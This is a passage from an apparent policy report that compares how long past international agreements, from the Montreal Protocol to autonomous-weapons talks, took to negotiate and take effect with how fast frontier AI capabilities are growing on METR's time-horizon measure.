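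Acting before the cause was settled probably saved only about 15 months. If governments had waited for the panel's report before opening talks and then moved at the same pace, the treaty would have taken effect in the spring of 1990. But nobody at Montreal could know that the proof was six months away. Far more time had passed between 1974 and 1985, when governments had a credible forecast but no visible harm.

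### DuPont's demand for proof

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the mid-1970s it told Congress and newspaper readers that it would stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health by destroying ozone. It argued that the theory was still unproven and that restrictions before then would do needless economic damage. This was a conditional commitment, but DuPont did not specify what evidence would be enough, and it would judge the evidence itself.

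DuPont resisted further rules, and in the early 1980s, when new American regulation looked unlikely, it cut back its research into substitutes. In September 1986, an American industry group accepted a limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont went further by supporting an international limit on emissions. Nobody had yet explained the ozone hole, but newer forecasts suggested that steady growth in CFC use would do serious damage. DuPont also had commercial reasons. A worldwide rule, unlike an American one, would bind its European competitors, and DuPont was well placed to sell whatever replaced CFCs. Historians disagree about how much each reason mattered.

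Even after the signing, DuPont opposed a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont did keep its promise within days of getting strong evidence. But that evidence had taken more than 13 years to get, and by then the hole had opened and the gases that caused it were already in the air. If governments had used DuPont's standard for a phase-out, they would not have signed the treaty in 1987. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also demanded proof but were less willing to accept it, as a later section describes.

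### Damage that outlasts the emissions

Delay was harmful because CFCs break down slowly. Governments can stop production, but they cannot remove what is already in the atmosphere. If a gas has an average lifetime of L years, the share of one year's emissions still in the air after t years is about e^(−t/L). With a lifetime of 100 years, roughly right for the refrigerant CFC-12, about 61% is left after 50 years and 37% after a century.

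Old products also keep leaking. Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) mentions building insulation and landfills as continuing sources. Molina and Rowland warned in 1974 that the gases take time to rise, so the damage would keep growing for a while after anyone noticed it. Levels of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000, eleven years after the first limits.

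If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to a 2022 scientific assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, an ABC report from November 2026 carried in The Pulse of NH, puts the recovery of the hole in the 2070s. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA attributes its size to unusual weather and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

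One exemption in the treaty may slow the ozone layer's recovery. Companies can still use ozone-destroying chemicals as feedstocks, the ingredients for making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report that governments allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% of the feedstock would escape and that production would decline. Instead, feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, this could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. The study's baseline recovery date is evidently later than the 2022 assessment's date of 2040, so 2073 and 2040 are not directly comparable.

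In 2009 the NASA scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues simulated a world without any treaty, in which production of these chemicals grew by 3% a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone compared with 1980, and by 2065 about two-thirds. But the simulation assumed that governments and companies would never react, even as the losses became obvious. It therefore shows the harm from never regulating CFCs, which is much greater than the harm from regulating them a few years late.

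The treaty also came too late to prevent the ozone hole, which had formed before anyone signed and will persist for about eight decades after the signing. But it came in time to prevent most of the much larger worldwide ozone loss that Newman's group simulated.

### A weak treaty that could tighten

The 1987 limits were too weak to stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below it from mid-1998. For halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, they only had to freeze their use from 1992.

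But the negotiators made the limits easy to tighten. Members had to review them in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from expert panels. They could then change the size and timing of the cuts through an "adjustment". If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided it represented at least half of the members' total consumption. An adjustment didn't need ratification by national parliaments. It bound every member, including those that had voted against it, and normally took effect six months after formal notice.

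The 50% cut also had an unusual default. It would take effect unless two-thirds of the members, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Countries that wanted to wait for more evidence therefore needed that majority to block the cut.

The first review led to a much stronger treaty. In London in June 1990, governments agreed that industrial countries would stop producing CFCs by 2000, and two years later they moved the date up to 1996. The London adjustments entered into force in 1991, and an amendment from the same meeting, which countries had to ratify, followed in 1992. An adjustment can change only the limits on gases the treaty already lists, so adding new gases requires an amendment.

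Trade rules gave countries a reason to join, since a country that stayed out could not easily profit by supplying members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force and later restrict imports of products that contained them. A non-member could avoid the ban by proving that it met the treaty's limits.

A threat was not enough to bring in many poorer countries. The treaty gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply, but in 1987 it offered only vague promises of help, and many stayed out at first, as the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* notes. At a meeting in London, governments created a fund to pay for the switch to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund still operates, and in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of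 it left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

Members later used the treaty to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which many companies had adopted to replace CFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they trap a great deal of heat. The Kigali Amendment of 15 October 2016 requires countries to phase them down, and the Ozone Secretariat expects it to reduce their projected production and use by more than 80% over 30 years. Even with an experienced institution in place, members took about seven years to agree on limits for this new group of gases, and the amendment entered into force in January 2019, about ten years after discussions began. Adjustments to existing limits could take effect within a year.

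### How far the comparison with AI holds

The CFC industry resembled frontier AI in some ways. A few companies made most CFCs, so governments knew whom to regulate. AI developers also depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips, which might allow rules like the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members. And scientists had forecast harm from a product that was useful and seemed safe in everyday use.

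The economics of CFCs and AI differ more. CFCs brought in only a few per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could hope to earn money from their replacements. A frontier AI company that stopped building more capable models would give up its main business. Governments also see military value in AI, whereas no country expected CFCs to decide a war. In that respect AI is closer to the nuclear case, where rivalry blocked agreement for years.

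In 1987 companies had good substitutes for CFCs in spray cans but not yet in most refrigerators and air conditioners, so the common claim that CFCs had substitutes and AI has none is only partly right. DuPont had neglected research on substitutes when it expected no regulation, and the treaty gave chemical companies a reason to resume it. Early AI rules might likewise encourage research into safer systems. But a refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, while the ability that makes an AI system dangerous, such as skill at finding weaknesses in software, may be what its customers want.

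Partial success was also worth more with CFCs than with AI. Each tonne of CFCs adds a little to the damage, so if there had been ten equal producers and one had refused to join, the other nine could still have removed 90% of the emissions. If the danger from AI comes from a single very capable system, one developer outside an agreement could cause most of the harm the agreement was meant to prevent.

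Governments could also base the CFC limits on how much ozone the gases could destroy. They multiplied the tonnes of each gas by its power to destroy ozone and added up the results. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used in training, but Newsom rejected that measure in his veto message because a small model might be just as dangerous as a large one.

Finally, anyone with the right instruments can check countries' reports of their own production against measurements of the atmosphere. This works even when the treaty's members disagree. At their November 2026 meeting, they discussed a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. A secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air, so inspectors would need access to chips, data centres or company records.

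## Treaties made quickly, treaties made in advance and talks that stalled

The nuclear and ozone treaties each took years to agree, but two famous cases are too few to tell whether that is normal. Lists of many treaties are better evidence, although they usually cover only the last step, from signature or adoption to entry into force.

### The last step often takes about two years

SIPRI's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2023), a list from a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives the dates of 21 worldwide treaties on weapons, war and war crimes. By January 2023, 19 of them had entered into force, after an average of 2.2 years. The times ranged from 66 days for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 to almost seven years for a 1980 convention on protecting nuclear material.

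KEI, an organisation that works on intellectual property, compared treaties in its field with agreements on other subjects, from climate change to children's rights. Its table lists the landmine convention as entering into force in 2009 instead of 1999. Correcting this lowers the average time to entry into force for the other agreements from 3.4 years to 2.9.

| Treaties that entered into force | Average years from signature or adoption | Median (middle value) |
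|---|---|---|
| Weapons, war and war crimes (SIPRI) | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Intellectual property (KEI) | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Other subjects (KEI, corrected) | 2.9 | 1.8 |

The number of ratifications a treaty requires explains little of these differences. The UN climate convention of 1992 needed 50 and took 1.9 years to enter into force. A 1973 agreement on how to classify the pictures in trademarks needed only five and took 12 years, probably because few governments were in a hurry.

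Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, examined the ratification of 61 environmental treaties that European countries had joined since 1972. She tested whether a country's wealth, its spending on environmental research and its citizens' concern about the environment were related to how long it took to ratify. She also wrote that negotiators have to make a treaty strict enough to be useful but not so strict that countries refuse to ratify it.

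Ratification is therefore seldom the main reason for a very long response time. The NPT, for example, entered into force eight years after the UN's unanimous resolution, and ratification took less than two of those years. Most of the time is spent getting governments to agree on a text, a stage these lists do not measure.

### Treaties that never took effect

The lists also leave out negotiations that failed. The Baruch Plan, for example, has no signing date, so it isn't counted in any average. Suppose governments start work on ten treaties. Five are in force after four years, and the other five are still under negotiation after twelve. A list of treaties in force would give a typical time of four years, even though only half of the ten were in force by then.

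Even a signed treaty may never take effect. A 1925 convention on the arms trade needed 14 ratifications and received 16, but many were conditional on other countries ratifying, so it never took effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named countries. Eight, including the United States, China and India, had not ratified it by January 2023, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. The signatories have still set up a worldwide network of stations to detect nuclear explosions. Governments can thus build verification for a treaty before it is binding, but someone has to fund it.

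### Six months after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the IAEA adopted two conventions. The first requires a country to tell others about an accident whose radiation could cross its borders, and it entered into force on 27 October 1986. The second covers helping a country after an accident, and it entered into force in February 1987.

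In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London policy institute, attribute this speed partly to the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate, and partly to the accident itself, which threatened lives in many countries and could not be ignored. Diplomats could also draw on voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The notification convention also needed the consent of only three countries.

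The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which took effect six months after Chernobyl, required little. It did not oblige anyone to make a reactor safer, and it left countries free to decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Governments adopted a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants only in 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, ten and a half years after the explosion. A treaty that required countries to report serious AI accidents might likewise come much sooner than one that limited what developers could build.

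### Ten days in Moscow

The Partial Test Ban Treaty looks even faster. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and had agreed on a text by 25 July. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it entered into force on 10 October, 87 days after the talks opened.

But governments had been calling for an end to testing since 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The three powers had held formal talks since October 1958. By early 1963, the main remaining dispute was over underground tests, which can resemble earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union offered three.

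The negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out of the treaty. Countries could detect other tests from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors. It protected people from most of the fallout but did not stop the arms race, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China, which were developing their own bombs, never joined.

| Starting point | Time to entry into force |
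|---|---|
| First calls for a ban, spring 1954 | 9.5 years |
| Formal talks, October 1958 | 4.9 years |
| Final talks, July 1963 | 87 days |

The outcome in the last row would not have been possible without the years of earlier talks, which had shown both sides exactly what they disagreed about. Bennett, whose study of ten treaties found similarly long preparation, describes arms control as one long conversation that sometimes produces a treaty. Diplomats work out definitions and methods of verification without knowing whether anyone will use them. An opening for a treaty then usually requires urgency, which may come from a horrific use of a weapon or the threat of a disaster. The two sides don't have to trust each other, provided the treaty serves the interests of both.

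Bennett concludes that giving up on disarmament work because politics is unfavourable would be irresponsible. The study supports this only in part. Its ten treaties were chosen partly for how many countries had ratified them, how well members complied and how much harm they had prevented, so it shows that successful treaties usually had long preparation, but not how often long preparation fails to produce one.

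### Bans on weapons that hardly existed

Governments have sometimes banned a weapon before anyone deployed it. Four agreements come close to being preemptive rules, and each entered into force less than three years after governments signed or adopted it.

| Agreement | What it bans | What it still allows | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon | Missiles that pass through space; spy satellites | 0.7 |
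| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor, except close to shore | Submarines with nuclear missiles | 1.3 |
| Environmental-modification convention, 1977 | Hostile changes to weather, oceans and other natural systems, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe | Smaller effects; research | 1.4 |
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Laser weapons designed to blind people permanently | Lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or disable sensors | 2.8 |

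These treaties show that governments sometimes make rules for technology that has not yet appeared, but they are weaker evidence that governments will do so for a technology they want.

The superpowers had little use for bombs in orbit because missiles on the ground were more accurate and easier to maintain and control. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile whose warhead would travel partway around the Earth in orbit. The United States accepted that this did not break the Outer Space Treaty, since the warhead would come down before completing a circuit. The treaty also forbids countries to claim territory on the Moon, so the United States gave up any such claim two and a half years before it landed there. That may have been the largest concession, but nobody had a practical plan for governing lunar land.

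The Seabed Treaty required its members to give up even less, because submarines can move and hide, unlike missiles fixed to the ocean floor. The convention on environmental modification was only partly preemptive, because American aircraft had already seeded clouds over supply routes in Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972 to lengthen the rainy season. The results were doubtful, and the United States renounced the practice before it signed the convention.

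The ban on blinding lasers came closest to requiring a real sacrifice. In 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable laser weapon for sale, and the Pentagon was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes. The Pentagon cancelled its project that October, the same month governments adopted the protocol. However, armies kept the lasers they valued most. SIPRI notes that the ban covers only weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so it does not cover a laser that blinds someone while guiding a bomb.

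Bennett counts relatively obsolete weapons among the areas where treaties have succeeded. Results have been mixed for technology that is highly complex or has both civil and military uses, and for weapons whose strategic effect is unclear. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. The space and laser agreements suggest that an early AI ban has the best chance if it covers a use that governments do not want anyway. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed, in a statement rather than a treaty, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision.

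A ban on something governments don't want to do today can still become useful if they later change their minds. In 2024, American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon, which Russia denied. If Russia put such a satellite into orbit, it would violate a rule it accepted in 1967, when it had no reason to refuse. Nobody knows whether that rule will be enough to stop Russia.

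### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike, are a case where governments started talks early on something they do want. The countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty to which the laser protocol belongs, began discussing them in May 2014. The weapons were mostly a prospect then, so the talks began about as early as a supporter of the lead-time argument could ask.

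By 2026 a group of government experts had agreed on possible elements of a set of rules. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the group left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Before the convention's review conference in November, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. In their joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), an Amnesty official said the weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat" because reports of tests and deployment were growing.

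The conference ran from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report. Diplomats said the organisers had cancelled some formal sessions because of Russian objections to the procedure. Negotiators spent hours of the final night arguing over a few words. The 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

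Governments agreed on two more years of work on regulating autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the expert group may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity, and noted that 163 countries had called for negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

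Even if the experts succeed, the rules are years away. The convention's three most recent protocols, on mines, blinding lasers and explosives left behind after wars, took 2.6 to 3 years to enter into force after governments adopted them. At that pace, a binding protocol adopted in November 2028 would probably take effect in mid-2031 at the earliest, 17 years after the first meeting.

The consensus rule does not fully explain the delay, because the same convention produced the laser protocol under the same rule. The larger difference is that armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas autonomous weapons may decide battles. Waiting for the technology to appear would not have helped, because countries that have tested such weapons and built them into their forces have more to lose from a ban than they did in 2014, as Collingridge would have expected. The talks have at least produced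 an agreed list of elements, which diplomats could use if an atrocity suddenly made governments willing to act.

Some observers and former military officials want willing countries to prepare for negotiations outside the convention. Governments negotiated the ban on anti-personnel landmines this way. In October 1996 Canada invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty, and they did. It entered into force in March 1999, less than two and a half years after the invitation. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left because they want mines for their own defence. A treaty among willing countries can be quick, but an agreement on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers.

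### What governments build after a crisis

COVID-19 shows that even a very large disaster may not break such deadlocks, although Chernobyl did and some people expect another disaster to do the same. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths in total. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency in January 2020, its members decided to negotiate an agreement in December 2021, and they adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. However, they left an annex unfinished, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is adopted. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement.

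The pandemic annex concerns samples and genetic data from dangerous germs. Poorer countries want a guaranteed share of the vaccines and drugs that companies make from this material, while richer countries with large drug industries are wary of binding obligations. Governments have much more to argue about than they did over the Chernobyl notification convention, because the annex would decide who gets scarce medicine in an emergency, while the convention only required countries to warn others.

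WHO members changed their existing rules more quickly. On 1 June 2024, they adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations that created a new alert level called a pandemic emergency. The amendments took effect for most members on 19 September 2025. Countries did not have to ratify them individually, because changes to the regulations bind every member that does not reject them in time. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments also take effect without individual ratification.

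Wilkinson and colleagues compared the pandemic with the 2008 financial crisis and WannaCry, a malicious program that in May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. They concluded that making rules after a crisis works best when governments can use institutions, experts and monitoring systems they already have.

| Crisis | What already existed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
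| Banking collapse, 2008 | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 and a forum of financial regulators | Stricter bank rules in many countries, and a stronger international board to watch for risks |
| WannaCry, 2017 | A new national cyber security centre in Britain, but no international body with authority over such attacks | Central coordination of cyber emergencies in Britain, but few new international rules |
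| COVID-19, 2020 | The WHO, without power to enforce its rules | Mostly separate national responses, and an agreement that is still incomplete |

The financial case was the most successful, but it took years. International regulators agreed on the new bank rules, known as Basel III, in December 2010, more than two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and countries began phasing them in only in 2013. Many developing countries had little say in rules that affected them.

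Three cases cannot show how much the institutions mattered on their own. In 2008 all the major economies were losing money at the same time, and regulators largely understood how the trouble spread from bank to bank. During the pandemic, governments disputed where the virus came from, blamed each other and competed for vaccines. The WHO had existed since 1948, so having an institution was not enough. Wilkinson and colleagues accept this and say it also helps when the problem is obvious, the harm falls on all the major powers alike, and people trust the experts.

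An AI crisis might not meet these conditions. If a model from an American company shut down hospitals in Asia, governments would probably argue about whether it was an accident, an attack or a customer's mistake. The harm would also be uneven, and a rival might see it as a chance to catch up. A crisis can make people act on a known danger, but by then the damage has been done. Microsoft had published a fix two months before the WannaCry attack, and many organisations had not installed it.

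### Can governments agree on AI in advance?

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht argues that a meaningful treaty is nearly impossible before very powerful AI arrives. His first reason is that the countries that matter would gain too little from one. The United States can regulate its own companies without foreign help, and to make a deal verifiable, both it and China would have to let outsiders examine secret models or chips. Smaller powers cannot offer enough to change this. They also know less about AI than the two countries they would like to restrain, which might see any proposal from them as an attempt to catch up.

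He adds that governments disagree about how important AI is. As evidence he cites an American plan to sort countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips. He argues that other governments would have fought hard over their places if they had understood what was at stake, but most hardly reacted.

Leicht's most original argument is that treaty talks last for years, during which governments will repeatedly discover that AI matters more than they thought, or in a different way, and will change what they want. Officials might begin by negotiating about deepfakes and copyright, but halfway through their leaders might decide that the real issue is military power or jobs. More senior people would then take over, with little reason to respect compromises that junior officials made for other purposes. Leicht says this happened with the European Union's AI Act, which started as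 a technical law on product safety and nearly failed once heads of government began to see AI as an economic prize.

He instead expects narrow agreements that come after a shock. One of his models is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships once Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race and the United States had little need to win it. Another is the 2015 deal that restricted Iran's nuclear program. He wants experts to prepare short, modular proposals that leaders can use in an emergency meeting.

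The autonomous-weapons talks support much of this. Governments started early, the technology became more valuable while they talked, and the countries with the most to lose refused to agree. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise think binding international rules for AI are nearly impossible without a crisis.

But governments' interests can also shift toward an agreement during long talks, as the superpowers' did before the NPT. A treaty can also allow for new knowledge through regular reviews, as the Montreal Protocol did. Leicht's reasoning is therefore stronger against a detailed treaty that fixes its limits at the start than against a modest one that members can adjust.

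The Iran deal also depended heavily on earlier work. Iran had joined the NPT decades before, so it already had a legal duty not to build a bomb, and the IAEA had trained inspectors who could check the new limits. Diplomats in 2015 could therefore write a narrow agreement. AI has no comparable treaty or inspectorate, and experts with a good draft ready would still lack people to enforce it. Bennett's advice to prepare the technical knowledge and legal groundwork before an opening comes partly answers Leicht. He agrees about the drafting but says less about who would carry out the inspections.

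More seriously, reactive agreements cannot prevent the first disaster. Leicht's examples include responses to dangerous AI spreading to rogue groups after someone has built it, and to AI-made pathogens that already threaten countries. Governments may learn from the first such event if it is survivable, as they did from Chernobyl. To prevent one that is not survivable, countries would have to rely on national laws, developers' own precautions or a treaty that he considers almost impossible to get.

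## Comparing the time rules take with the time AI may leave

A government that waits for persuasive evidence of a danger before it starts on a rule will still be in time if its response takes no longer than the danger takes to arrive. Past treaties give a rough idea of how long a response takes. How much warning governments get depends on how fast AI improves and when they start to believe in the danger. In 2026, forecasts of when AI would outperform most human experts ranged from 2027 to 2050.

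### The stages of a response

| Stage | What has to happen | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Governments agree on what kind of rule the problem needs | Almost two years from the COVID-19 emergency to the decision to negotiate |
| Negotiation or drafting | They agree on a text | Nine months of formal talks for the Montreal Protocol, after three years on the Vienna Convention |
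| Ratification or enactment | Enough countries, or a legislature, approve the text | 2.2 years on average for the treaties on weapons and war in SIPRI's list |
| Building the regulator and the means of verification | Officials hire staff and develop ways to detect cheating | 27 years from the NPT's entry into force to the Additional Protocol, which helps inspectors find hidden work |
| Compliance | Companies or armed forces change what they do | 4.5 years from the Montreal Protocol's entry into force to its first compulsory cut |

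Recognition here means deciding what to do about a danger that governments already accept as real. A later section covers how long evidence takes to persuade them that a danger exists.

Adding up the last column would exaggerate the response time. The examples come from different treaties, and governments can work on several stages at once. The IAEA, for instance, was running before anyone drafted the NPT. The response time depends on the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another.

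### Four past responses against three warning times

The table below compares four periods from earlier sections with warnings of one, three and ten years.

| Time the response took | 1 year of warning | 3 years of warning | 10 years of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months (Chernobyl to the convention on reporting accidents) | In time | In time | In time |
| 3 years 7 months (ozone-hole paper to the Montreal Protocol's entry into force) | 2 years 7 months late | 7 months late | In time |
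| 14.5 years (first paper on CFCs to the same date) | 13.5 years late | 11.5 years late | 4.5 years late |
| 25 years (first nuclear test to the NPT) | 24 years late | 22 years late | 15 years late |

The table's rows measure different things, and the six-month row covers only a duty to report accidents. The two longest periods start from a scientific theory and a weapons test, so they include years in which governments did not yet want the rule. They can be fairly compared only with a warning period that also starts at the first sign of danger. The table also classes each rule as either in time or late, although a late rule may still prevent part of the harm.

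Nobody knows which row or column will apply to AI, but a person can give each one a probability. Only four of the twelve cells are in time, so if the response time doesn't depend on the warning time, the chance of being in time is:

P(6 months) + P(3 years 7 months) × P(10 years of warning)

In an invented example, an official gives the four response times probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and the three warning times 30%, 40% and 30%. The chance of responding in time is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 25%. A second official gives the response times the same probabilities but thinks a ten-year warning is 80% likely, which raises the chance to 50%.

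Suppose that preparation raises the chance of a six-month response from 10% to 40% and lowers the chance of the next-fastest response from 50% to 20%. This helps the first official, who expects a shorter warning, much more than the second. The first official's chance of being in time rises from 25% to 46%, while the second's rises from 50% to 56%.

The two times probably affect each other. An obvious and imminent danger might make governments hurry, while a race between rival countries could both speed up AI and slow down negotiations. If so, each cell needs its own probability, not the product of its row and column probabilities. All these figures assume that the harm will come if nobody prevents it, so anyone deciding whether a rule is worth its burdens still has to multiply them by the chance that the danger is real.

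### How METR measures the pace of AI

The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The curve has this form:

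chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. If β were 0.6, a model with a horizon of ten hours would complete about 80% of tasks that take a person one hour.

Estimates of how quickly the horizon doubles depend on the starting year and the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR's older task set gave 165 days for the period since 2023. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

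These differences become very large over the 43 months that passed between the ozone-hole paper and the Montreal Protocol's entry into force.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 43 months | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | About 6 | About 70 times |
| 131 days | About 10 | About 1,000 times |
| 4 months | About 11 | About 1,700 times |
| 89 days | About 15 | About 27,000 times |

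If the horizon were 16 hours at the start, six doublings would take it to just over half a year of full-time work, and eleven would take it to about 16 years. If governments responded to AI as fast as they did to the ozone hole, their rule might therefore cover very different systems from the ones that had alarmed them.

### Why 43 months of doublings is not a forecast

The table multiplies a past rate by a period of time, but the rate could change. The forum post *METR time horizons* estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but forecasts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Recent progress has come partly from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. They can't keep expanding it so quickly once it takes up a large share of their spending on computing power.

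*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of growth curve to METR's results and finds that all of them match equally well, so the data can't settle whether growth is steady or speeding up. The horizon would reach 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033 on the steady curve, and between mid-2028 and early 2032 on one that bends upwards.

Doublings of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. So going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

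METR also warned in its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. A model that completes nearly all the tasks gives little information about its limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and that correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

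Errors of this kind matter less for the comparison with treaties than they may seem to. At a doubling time of four months, a 20% error shifts the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by about six weeks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

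The larger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new results from METR. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

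*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of its own researchers' work, reports that in October 2026 the company's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a time horizon of no more than a few hours for this kind of work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from OpenAI and Google, that influential forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do and that the gap is widening.

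Naam is right that a horizon measured on neat tasks doesn't carry over to messy ones. But OpenAI's figures also show fast growth. In March, its agents succeeded at 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. In October, they succeeded at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, which are twice as long. The comparison is rough, because researchers may have been giving the agents different kinds of work by then.

Time horizons also don't measure danger. Knowing when AI could help make a biological weapon requires tests of that ability, not the average length of the software tasks AI can complete.

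### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called this number very uncertain.

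Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

Five days later the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, mainly because of this assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They use the term to mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

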